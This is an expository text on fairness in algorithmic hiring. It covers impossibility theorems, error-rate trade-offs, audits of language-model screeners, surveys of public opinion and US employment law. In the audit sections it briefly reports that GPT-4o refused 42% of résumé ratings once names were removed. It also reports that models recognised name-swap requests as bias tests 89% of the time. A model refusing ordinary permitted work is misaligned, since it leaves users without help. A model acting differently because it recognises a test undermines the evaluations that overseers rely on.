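The gap between groups may be real and still be partly the result of how employers screen. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to meet a requirement in the knowledge that an algorithm will judge them. In hiring, the requirement might be a skill that takes time and money to learn. If an offer is worth *r* to someone and qualifying costs her *c*, she qualifies when

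*c* ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR)

The term in brackets is how much qualifying raises her chance of an offer. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are low enough.

Ranking by score gives the Blues and Greens different incentives. Qualifying raises a Blue's chance of an offer from 20% to 80%, but a Green's only from 6% to 50%. If an offer is worth $10,000, a Blue would spend up to $6,000 to qualify and a Green only about $4,400. The screen could therefore help maintain the gap it measures, even while its scores remain calibrated. Equal error rates would give both groups the same incentive, but a weaker one of about $3,800, because more unqualified Greens and fewer qualified Blues would get offers. An equal lottery would give neither group an incentive to train, because qualifying wouldn't change anyone's chance of an offer.

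Penn and Patty prove that someone who controls both the algorithm and the value of an offer can always achieve equal error rates and predictive parity together, without discouraging anyone from qualifying. That person first equalizes the error rates, adding randomness to the decisions if necessary, and then adjusts what an offer is worth to each group until the base rates match. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because equal base rates are one of its exceptions.

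Equalizing base rates may require making a job offer worth more to one group than to the other. If qualifying is costlier for Greens across the board, equal rewards will always leave them with a lower base rate, so the employer would have to offer them more, such as a larger signing bonus. Equal rewards can work if there is some positive cost such that the same share of each group can qualify for less. Penn and Patty compare unequal rewards to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income, but they don't recommend unequal rewards for any particular case.

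The model is general and hasn't been fitted to hiring data. It assumes that people can anticipate how the algorithm will treat them, but most applicants know little about the software that screens them. It also doesn't fix the number of jobs, whereas our employer has only 70. If more Greens trained for those jobs, each qualified applicant's chance of getting one would fall, and so would the incentive to train. One firm's screen probably has little effect on what people choose to learn, unless many other firms use the same one.

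An employer or a public agency could test whether the screening rule affects base rates by announcing a new rule in some regions before others and recording how many people in each group train for the job. If more Greens trained where the new rule gave them a better return on training, the old rule partly caused their old base rate. If not, the cost of training more likely explains it, and subsidized courses would be a better remedy than a new cut-off.

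## How large the conflict is in actual hiring

The impossibility theorem shows that an employer has to give something up when base rates differ, but it doesn't show how much. In the running example, the employer can expect 56 good hires if it ranks by score and about 47 if it equalizes error rates. Real employers could lose more or less than this, depending on how many posts they are filling, how well they can predict performance and how closely they want the error rates to match.

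### Where the nine good hires go

The Greens set the limit in the example, because the score separates good from bad applicants less well among them. The employer does best to make offers to all 20 high-scoring Greens and to some share *q* of the 80 low-scoring ones. Good Greens then have a chance of 0.5 + 0.5*q* of getting an offer, and bad Greens a chance of (4 + 64*q*)/68. The Blues must have the same two rates. Since 82 of the 200 applicants are good and 118 are bad, filling 70 posts requires

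82(0.5 + 0.5*q*) + 118(4 + 64*q*)/68 = 70

This gives *q* = 0.145, or about 12 low-scoring Greens, and the rates given earlier of about 57% for good applicants and 20% for bad ones. The Blues get 38 offers and the Greens get 32. Altogether, about 15 low scorers replace 15 high scorers, which is why the employer makes nine fewer good hires. The employer also gives up predictive parity.

| Rule | Blue, score 0.8 | Blue, score 0.2 | Green, score 0.8 | Green, score 0.2 | Good hires |
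|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56 |
| Equal error rates | 70% | 7% | 100% | 15% | 47 |
| Error rates within five points | 78% | 0% | 100% | 14% | 49 |

Each percentage is an applicant's chance of an offer. In the last row, a small tolerance recovers about two of the nine good hires, mainly because the employer no longer has to hire low-scoring Blues to make the rates match.

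### How much a small tolerance helps

When there are 70 posts to fill, no way of hiring meets all three of Chouldechova's criteria to within five points. If each error rate differs between the two groups by at most five points, the share of hires who are good still differs by at least ten points.

With 50 posts, though, the employer can come close to meeting every criterion. Suppose it makes offers to 29 high-scoring Blues, all 20 high-scoring Greens and one low-scoring Green. The true-positive rates are 46% for Blues and 51% for Greens, the false-positive rates are 12% and 7%, and the shares of good hires are 80% and 77%. Before rounding, every gap is under five percentage points. The employer can expect 39.4 good hires, compared with 40 if it hired only high scorers. The conflict nearly disappears because there are almost enough high scorers in both groups to fill the posts.

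Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that approximate fairness is often possible in real data too. They searched five datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census surveys, for lists of people that satisfied all three criteria to within a small margin. They capped the share of correct selections at 70% to represent an imperfect model. In 29 of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, they found such a list for at least one list length.

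Other factors mattered besides the size of the gap in base rates. For a German exam, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no list satisfied the criteria. For a question about travel time, the base rates of different racial groups were up to 21 points apart but closer to 50%, and lists of between 5% and 55% of the people satisfied them. Shorter lists generally made the criteria easier to satisfy, as in the running example.

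These results are better evidence that such lists exist than that an employer could find them. The computer program that searched for the lists had access to everyone's true outcome and could select errors that made the rates match, while an employer has only scores. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable model, and none of their data record hiring decisions.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the minimum departure from fairness when both selection rates and error rates matter. For a yes-or-no decision,

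gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

The last term measures how well the decision separates good from bad applicants in either group. In the running example with equal error rates, the gap in selection rates equals this limit, at about seven points. To halve that gap while keeping the error rates equal, the employer would have to halve TPR − FPR, and could then expect only about 38 good hires.

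The researchers also computed the best possible rules for two US income datasets and for COMPAS. With exactly equal error rates, decisions about the group that was harder to predict could still be as informative as any cut-off on the score allowed. Relaxing the requirement made decisions more informative only for the group that was easier to predict. In the running example that group is the Blues, who are also worse off when the employer equalizes the rates.

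### Changing the cut-offs afterwards

An employer that buys screening software usually can't retrain the model, but it may be able to change how it uses the scores. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro described a method that gives each group its own cut-off, with some randomness if necessary, so that the error rates match. Employers might not be legally allowed to use separate cut-offs.

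*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely available version of this method in eight evaluations, covering areas such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. None concerned hiring, and two used the same law school data. When the aim was equal selection rates, the method narrowed the gap in selection rates in nine of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where it had been less than five.

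Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. For example, the COMPAS test data included a single Native American defendant, whose outcome alone could determine the largest measured gap. When Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when the cut-offs were based on data not used to train the model. An employer with few applicants from some group could easily measure gaps on too few people or base cut-offs on the model's training data.

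Equalizing rates can also make decisions worse. One loan model flagged borrowers in the poorest quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the richest quarter. The correction brought the ratio close to 1 by flagging about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. An employer that screens for interviews could likewise equalize rates by rejecting more people from every group, but an employer with a fixed number of posts can't.

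The loss in accuracy varied widely. In one evaluation on the law school data, all three models reduced the gap in selection rates by at least 96%, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for two of them and by only one point for the third. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy lost to fairness, because the tool also changed what the models maximized.

### Accuracy and diversity in employment tests

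Personnel psychologists have studied a similar trade-off for decades. They measure how well a test works by its *validity*, the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. For many years, the standard estimate for tests of cognitive ability was 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for having performance data only on people who were hired. They lowered the estimate to 0.31 and ranked structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, first, at 0.42.

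The two methods also affect diversity very differently. In US data, white applicants score on average about 0.8 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on cognitive tests, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in structured interviews.

The next table shows what these figures would mean for an employer that hires the top 35% of applicants from two groups of equal size. It assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that interview and test scores are unrelated within each group.

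| Method | Validity | Gap in scores (standard deviations) | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test | 0.31 | 0.80 | 49% and 21% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.25 | 40% and 30% |
| Best combination of both | 0.52 | 0.68 | 47% and 23% |

An employer that replaces the test with the interview improves both accuracy and diversity. It faces a trade-off only if it already uses the interview and is considering adding the test, which would raise validity by 0.10 but make the selection rates much less equal. Test scores and interview ratings are usually somewhat correlated, so the actual gain in validity would probably be smaller.

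The gap in performance can also be much smaller than the gap in scores. If the cognitive test predicts performance in the same way for both groups, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations in scores corresponds to an expected gap of 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.25 standard deviations, in performance. Ranking applicants by a weak test can therefore produce very different selection rates for groups whose expected performance differs only modestly.

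### Interviewing unfamiliar candidates

Many employers do not yet have to choose between quality and diversity. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied how a Fortune 500 company chose people to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They used its past applications to compare its recruiters with two algorithms.

The first algorithm, a conventional model, picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second, an exploring model, also took account of how uncertain each estimate was. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 50%, give or take five points, and another has 45%, give or take 20. The conventional model picks the first applicant. The exploring model compares the tops of the two ranges, 55% and 65%, and picks the second. By interviewing her, the company also learns more about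 applicants like her. Both algorithms updated their estimates as results came in, but only the exploring model was designed to seek out such information.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees later hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms selected applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The conventional model selected fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the recruiters did, while the exploring model selected more than twice as many. There does seem to be a trade-off between the two algorithms, since the exploring model led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews. But compared with the recruiters, it improved both quality and diversity.

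The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues based the estimates on the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had picked out good applicants by something the data didn't record. But the company had assigned applications to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no such skill.

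A more serious limitation is that "hired" reflects the judgment of the company's interviewers. If they were biased, the algorithms learned to predict biased decisions. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees. Among these, both algorithms' scores were more closely related to later performance than were the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

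Even without data on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It also selected better-quality interviewees than a conventional model with group quotas.

Exploration helps because the company knew little and could learn more. The theorem still applies, since the company's groups could still have different base rates and different error rates. In the running example, the employer has nothing to learn from exploration because it already knows exactly what share of applicants with each score would perform well.

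### What an audit of a real pipeline can measure

Auditors often have even less information than that company did. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, between 2017 and 2022. The agency's analysts searched a commercial platform for candidates and drew up shortlists for employers. The study used a method from Eticas, the auditing firm where Galdón-Clavell works.

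Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes. But in the middle salary range, women's shortlisting rate was only 79% of men's, and women aged 46 to 55 also did worse. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An auditor who compared only the people in the system would have missed this absence. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

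None of this shows whether the agency met the criteria in the theorem. The data did not include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell could therefore compare selection rates, but not calibration or the error rates for good and bad candidates. For example, the records don't show how well suited to the job a woman who missed a shortlist was.

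### Swapping the names on a résumé

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing qualifications by inventing candidates. If two applications are identical except for the name, any consistent difference in how a system treats them must come from the name.

Gao and colleagues used this method to test 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,007 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. In each pair, one profile had a name common among white Americans and the other had a name common among Black Americans. After they dropped a few incomplete cases, 24,024 pairs remained for each model.

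GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. The gap among human employers was 1.6 points in the experiment on 108 large US firms described earlier. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested.

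The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear preference. The apparent change between generations rests on a single early model, so it is better evidence that newer models don't have its bias than that models in general have reversed it.

An average gap can also hide how often the name mattered, since a model that favoured each name equally often would have no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-coded name in 953 and the Black-coded name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. The later model with the largest gap, Llama 3.1 8B, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total.

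Other audits have found different patterns. Roy and colleagues found that names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, caused little or no bias in four models. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-format résumés and found that female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Four of the five models showed a significant preference. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to answer 42% of the time.

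### When the test affects the result

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask models to judge applicants. An earlier experiment on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

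The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. A candidate's position in the list had a clearer effect. Being listed first improved a candidate's place in a ranking of four by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study shows that list order can matter about as much as demographic bias, but not that it matters more.

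The obvious name-swap test, ranking four identical applications with different names, was uninformative because the models always declared a tie when allowed to. They also always tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were concealing a racial preference. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings where the candidates also differed in quality and the test was harder to recognize.

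They also nearly reported a bias that wasn't there. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring requests, candidates with Black-coded names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower. But in that smaller sample, those names had by chance appeared on weaker applications. Comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the difference to about 0.01. An employer could make the same error when comparing its own applicants' scores, and it usually can't repeat the comparison with identical applications.

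A null result is also reassuring only if the model can distinguish good candidates from bad ones, because a model that answered at random would show no preference for any name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the phrase "Illusion of Neutrality" for tools that appear unbiased because they are poor at the task.

### Identical treatment with unequal errors

Name-swap audits test whether a system treats candidates alike when only their names differ. Such equal treatment is compatible with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, whatever the base rates are. A system that never sees names or group membership, and can't infer them, will always pass these audits.

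The score in the running example would pass too, since it would stay the same if someone changed only "Blue" to "Green" on an application. Yet ranking by that score still gives good Blues a better chance of an offer than good Greens, because their applications differ in other ways.

Equalizing the error rates would make the employer fail the audit, because a Blue who scored 0.8 would have a 70% chance of an offer while a Green with an identical application would be certain to get one. The employer can't avoid this by designing a cleverer rule for the same scores. If it ignores group membership and gives every high scorer a chance *h* of an offer and every low scorer a chance *l*, good Blues have a chance of 0.8*h* + 0.2*l* and good Greens have a chance of 0.5*h* + 0.5*l*. These are equal only if *h* = *l*, which makes hiring a lottery and produces about 29 good hires.

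## Which principle people apply to jobs

An employer that equalizes error rates has to treat some identical applications differently, and applicants may not accept that. Researchers often study what people consider fair by having them divide money or other goods that can be shared. A job offer goes to one person, so those results are only indirect evidence about hiring.

### Dividing money and medicine

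Deutsch expected a group's main goal to determine which principle its members apply. Gilgen (2022), in *Disentangling Justice*, tested a version of this idea by asking people to divide a sum of money among friends, employees, family members or scholarship applicants, whose merit and need varied. The participants came from the Swiss general population and from two universities, Bern and Princeton. Gilgen concludes that "fair is what works best for the relationship", which fits Deutsch's hypothesis, and that people's wider social context also shapes their judgments. The scholarship applicants are the closest to job applicants, but the money could be split among them, and a job usually can't be. The results therefore don't show whether someone who gives a needy student a larger share of the money would also choose him for a job.

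In experiments that Miller reviews, people also gave need more weight among friends. In one small experiment, researchers told half the participants to divide goods justly between two recipients, one needier than the other. This instruction increased the weight of need when the recipients were casual acquaintances but reduced it when they were close friends. Some of the extra help for needy friends may therefore be generosity, but need can still count as a matter of justice between casual acquaintances.

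People rarely apply one principle alone. In another experiment, participants gave some weight to recipients' contributions even when they were allocating medicine. Donated organs are more like jobs than medicine is, because an organ can't be divided among recipients. According to a study Miller cites, people without medical training were fairly evenly split on whether urgent cases should get scarce organs even when their prospects were uncertain. Medical professionals gave more weight to long-term survival.

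In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) compared a hypothetical survey with an experiment in which participants' choices could set a real person's monthly earnings, anywhere from $500 to $5,700. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that people's answers to hypothetical questions about pay reflect the choices they would make if the consequences were real. The same is probably true of surveys about jobs, though nobody in the experiment had to turn an applicant away.

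### Who should lose a job

Dismissals raise much the same question as hiring, because someone has to go without a job. *Firing Aversion*, a post on the blog Bet On It, describes a study in which people in several countries gave reasons for dismissing one worker rather than another. Performance that no longer justified the salary was one of the top two reasons among English, German and Spanish respondents. Other common reasons were that the worker's youth or skills gave them a good chance of finding a new job.

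These reasons can conflict. A highly skilled worker would be the last dismissed under equity but might be among the first under need, because another firm would soon hire her. The respondents seem to have accepted both kinds of reason. Views on dismissal aren't a perfect guide to views on hiring, though, because employees, unlike applicants, may have earned some loyalty through years of service.

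### Men, women and scarce jobs

In the World Values Survey, a survey of people's beliefs in many countries, respondents say whether they agree that when jobs are scarce, men "should have more right to a job than women". They also say whether employers should then put people of their own country ahead of immigrants. The quoted wording is from EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego.

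The Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries a similar question about men and women. Axios' *Global poll* (2020) reports some of the results.

| Country | Say men should have more right to scarce jobs |
|---|---|
| India | 79% |
| Philippines | 75% |
| South Korea | 52% |
| Russia | 45% |
| Italy | 40% |
| Mexico | 39% |
| United States | 13% |

The figures vary by survey. In the World Values Survey's 2017 data for the United States, catalogued in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 4.7% of 2,596 respondents agreed, 79.2% disagreed and 15.9% chose "neither". The "neither" option may explain part of the difference from Pew's 13%. VoxDash's *When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job* pools answers from about 86,000 people in an earlier wave, of whom 37% agreed and 43% disagreed. The pooled percentages depend heavily on which countries took part.

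Some people who support women's right to work still put men first when there aren't enough jobs. In a 22-nation survey by the Pew Research Center (2010), 61% of Egyptians thought women should be able to work outside the home, but 75% thought men had more right to a job when jobs were scarce, so at least 36% held both views.

These answers are harder to match to a principle, because the question mentions neither qualifications nor hardship. Some people may agree because they assume that men support families, which is a claim of need. Sex is a poor measure of need, however, since ranking people by sex would put a bachelor with savings ahead of a single mother. Others may think that women belong at home. People who disagree might want employers to hire by merit, by need or by lottery. The surveys therefore measure how many people reject equal claims for men and women, but not which of the three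 principles the rest would choose.

### Understanding a fairness rule

Researchers have also described the criteria from computer science in words and asked people what they think of them. The answers mean little unless people understand the descriptions. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people do in two online surveys of 147 and 349 American adults. They presented each criterion as a rule a manager had to follow. Under statistical parity, for example, women's share of job offers had to equal their share of applicants.

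Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule implied. One was whether it always let the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, as the running example showed. In the first survey, which covered only statistical parity, the average score was 6.2 out of 9. Participants who explained the rule incorrectly in their own words averaged 4.2, about what guessing would produce. Those who said they had used their own idea of a fair decision instead of the rule averaged 4.9.

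The second survey added equal error rates and rules that equalized only one kind of error. Participants had the most trouble understanding the rule that qualified men and qualified women must be equally likely to miss out on an offer. This rule is equivalent to equal true-positive rates, which many computer scientists consider a better criterion than statistical parity. More educated participants understood the rules better. Participants with low comprehension scores tended to express less negative views of the rule they had read, so some apparent support for a criterion may come from people who don't know what it requires.

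### Why applicants like blind algorithms

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine finding an advertisement for a suitable job. All of them read a notice that the company screened applicants with algorithms designed to be fair with respect to race, gender and other protected characteristics. One group read only this notice, and each of the other three read one additional statement: that the algorithms ignored those characteristics, that they ensured similar interview rates for Black and white applicants, or that they ensured similar interview rates for qualified Black and white applicants.

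The middle column of the table gives the procedure's average fairness rating, from 1 to 5. The last column shows how strongly participants agreed that the algorithms had the feature their notice described, compared with people who read only the basic notice.

| Added statement | Fairness of the procedure | Recognized the feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | – |
| Ignores protected characteristics | 3.57 | 3.93 against 2.74 |
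| Similar interview rates for all applicants | 3.31 | 3.68 against 3.45 |
| Similar interview rates for qualified applicants | 3.39 | 3.85 against 3.64 |

Blindness got the highest rating, although an earlier theoretical paper by some of the same researchers had predicted it would do the least to signal a fair procedure. Blindness had a clear benefit among women and participants who identified as non-binary or another gender, but not among men.

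We can learn much less from the experiment about the other two criteria, because participants didn't reliably notice them. The last two differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The basic notice may partly explain this, since it already promised fair recruitment, which people could have taken to include equal outcomes or opportunities. Morse and colleagues also report that promising similar rates for qualified applicants made the algorithms seem less fair than the basic notice did, but the average ratings of overall fairness were almost identical, at 3.45 and 3.43. The statistical model behind their claim compares each notice with the average of all four, rather than with the basic notice, because of how the researchers coded the groups.

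People may like blindness because it is easy to understand and sounds like equal treatment. But a blind system can still have unequal error rates, as the running example showed. Participants didn't see error rates, so the study can't show whether they would still prefer a blind system after seeing them.

Such information can change people's minds, at least in medicine. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, recruited mainly through technical and university networks, rated imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they were shown no difference between the groups or given no information about differences. When they learned that separate models had achieved, say, 88% accuracy for one group and 78% for the other, they often considered it fairer for a combined system to keep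 the gap. They also cared about its cause, but the paper's summaries are inconsistent about whether a shortage of data about one group made the gap more or less acceptable.

### What job seekers complain about

Job seekers raise many concerns that none of these criteria covers. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 216,441 posts written between 2019 and 2023 on r/jobs, a large Reddit forum. A text classifier marked 28,567 of them (13%) as concerning fairness in hiring. The researchers then read and coded 870 posts and found four themes.

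One theme was discrimination, including discrimination over characteristics the law often doesn't protect, such as hairstyle or living in another city. Another was that trivial parts of the process might count against people, such as a CV's layout or a refusal to answer an optional question. Posters also complained that employers misread qualifications, and some worried about how employers would judge a foreign degree or a short stay in a bad job. The last theme was the power that employers and recruitment platforms have over applicants.

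Most posters who complain about qualifications accept that merit should decide who gets a job, but object to how employers measure it. None of the four themes is that jobs should go to whoever needs them most. This is only weak evidence that people reject need as a principle, because people who write about a rejection have a reason to argue that they were qualified. Posters also usually had no direct evidence of bias, so the study is a better guide to what job seekers fear than to how often bias occurs.

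Some people object to automation itself, and no choice among fairness criteria would answer that objection. He and colleagues cite a finding by Lavanchy and colleagues that applicants consider algorithmic hiring less fair even when it favours them.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports interviews mainly with people in Denmark who had dealt with one recruitment agency. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which adopts the earlier paper's recommendations, says the interviewees included job seekers, recruiters and company representatives. One of the measures that best matched the interviewees' concerns was conditional demographic parity (also called conditional statistical parity), which compares selection rates only among similar candidates.

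The formula is the researchers' own translation of the interviews, and it doesn't specify which candidates count as similar. In the running example, ranking satisfies the formula if similar candidates are those with the same score, but not if they are those in hardship. So people can agree on conditional parity and still disagree about merit and need.

### How language models divide scarce goods

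If employers let language models make these choices, the models' own standards will matter. Two studies from 2026 examined how models judge the allocation of scarce goods, but neither was about jobs.

In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure, and judged whether their share was acceptable or they would rather swap. Some divisions were envy-free, meaning no pirate would prefer another's share. Others met weaker standards, such as giving each pirate at least a quarter of the treasure's value as that pirate saw it.

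Most models were stricter than people. On one set of divisions that met the quarter standard or a looser one, people who could see everyone's shares accepted their own 86% of the time. DeepSeek-70B accepted 73% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted only 19% of the time. The models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions. The wording of the question also affected which standard the models applied.

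If all 200 applicants in the running example want a job, the 130 who miss out will envy the 70 who are hired, whatever rule the employer uses. A model that accepted only envy-free outcomes would therefore reject every possible list of hires. An equal lottery avoids envy before the draw, when everyone has the same chance, but not after it. The treasure study also left out merit and need, so it doesn't show how a model would weigh them.

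Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) did include need in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 invented cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible options based on conflicting values. Every model favoured justice over the other values, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. Most of those choices reflected equal distribution, and fewer reflected need.

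But the cases set justice against other values, such as a patient's autonomy, so the models weren't choosing directly between equal distribution and need. The paper's definition of equality also covers whether a very expensive treatment takes too much of a limited budget, so a model's refusal of such a treatment because of its cost doesn't show that it favors equal distribution. The results also depended on who was making the decision. The odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual would decide as when a committee would. A model might similarly give a hiring panel different advice than it would give a single manager, but nobody tested that here.

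### What popular support can prove

Miller gives two reasons for philosophers to take public opinion seriously. Principles of justice are meant to guide people's conduct, so they have to connect with beliefs people already hold. Philosophers also have biases. In 1999, 80% of American philosophers called themselves liberal and 5% conservative, compared with 18% and 37% of the public. Miller suspects that many philosophers dismiss desert, which the public values, because they already doubt that people are responsible for their actions.

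These are good reasons to consult the public, but they don't make a popular principle right. If they did, men would have a stronger claim than women to scarce jobs in India and an equal one in the United States. Miller allows a theory to set aside some popular judgments for good reasons. One good reason is that people misunderstood the question, as many of Saha and colleagues' participants did. Another is that a judgment depends on a false belief, such as the belief that every man supports a family.

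Even so, employers have a practical reason to care what people think of their rules. The economist Matthias Sutter and his coauthors ran a field experiment on layoffs and found that productivity fell by 12% among the workers who kept their jobs. The evidence suggested that these workers were reacting to what they saw as unfair treatment of their colleagues, rather than to new doubts about the job or the managers' competence. Existing staff might react the same way to a hiring rule they consider unjust, though probably less strongly, since it would affect strangers rather than colleagues.

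An employer who believes an unpopular rule is right may not win people over by explaining it better. Saha and colleagues found that the participants who understood a rule best tended to be the most critical of it.

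## What employment law requires and forbids

US law doesn't require private employers to hire by merit, lottery or need. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes forbid discrimination by age and disability. Within those limits, an employer may favour the owner's relatives. Merit is the default in practice because it is the easiest rule to defend when one group gets fewer jobs than another.

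### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer commits *disparate treatment* if it intentionally treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Giving Greens a lower cut-off would count, even if the aim was to help them.

*Disparate impact* does not require such an intention. It covers neutral practices that disadvantage one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

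Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, describes the three steps of a case. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

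The usual benchmark at the first step is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the running example, ranking by score selects 20% of Greens and 50% of Blues. The ratio is 0.4, so the employer would have to justify using the score.

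The employer has a good defense if it can prove that its scores are as accurate as the example assumes. The 1978 guidelines also cover unfairness to a group, which depends on whether a gap in scores reflects a gap in job performance. That standard is close to Cleary's criterion from the 1960s, and the score meets it. None of the three steps requires equal error rates, so it is not unlawful in itself for a good Green to have a 50% chance of an offer while a good Blue has an 80% chance.

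The third step could matter more. A rejected applicant could propose structured interviews, which do better than cognitive tests on accuracy and diversity. The employer would probably reply that interviewing thousands of people costs far more than testing them.

### The ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s, US public employment offices used an aptitude test whose results they reported as percentiles within each racial group. Two people with the same raw score could therefore receive different reported scores. Congress ended this in 1991 by forbidding employers to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

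The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the standard technical remedy for unequal error rates. Lawyers can dispute whether a résumé-screening score is an employment test, but even if a court decided it was not, an employer that used separate cut-offs would still face a claim of disparate treatment.

The employer can still use rules that ignore group membership, such as a lottery. But for a lottery to reach the four-fifths ratio, low scorers would need at least half the chance that high scorers get, or about 26% for low scorers and 52% for high scorers. That would reduce the expected number of good hires to only 36.

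Better information is a more promising remedy. Suppose the employer gives every low scorer the short work test described earlier. It identifies 16 Greens, 14 of whom are good, and 10 Blues, 9 of whom are good. The employer hires those 26 and fills the other 44 posts by lottery among the high scorers. A good Green then has a 75% chance of an offer, and a good Blue has a 68% chance.

| Rule | Offers to Blues | Offers to Greens | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Good hires |
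|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 56 |
| Separate cut-offs for equal error rates | 38 | 32 | 0.82 | 47 |
| Lottery that just meets four-fifths | 39 | 31 | 0.80 | 36 |
| Work test for all low scorers | 41 | 29 | 0.69 | 58 |
| Need first | 20 | 50 | 0.40 | 26 |

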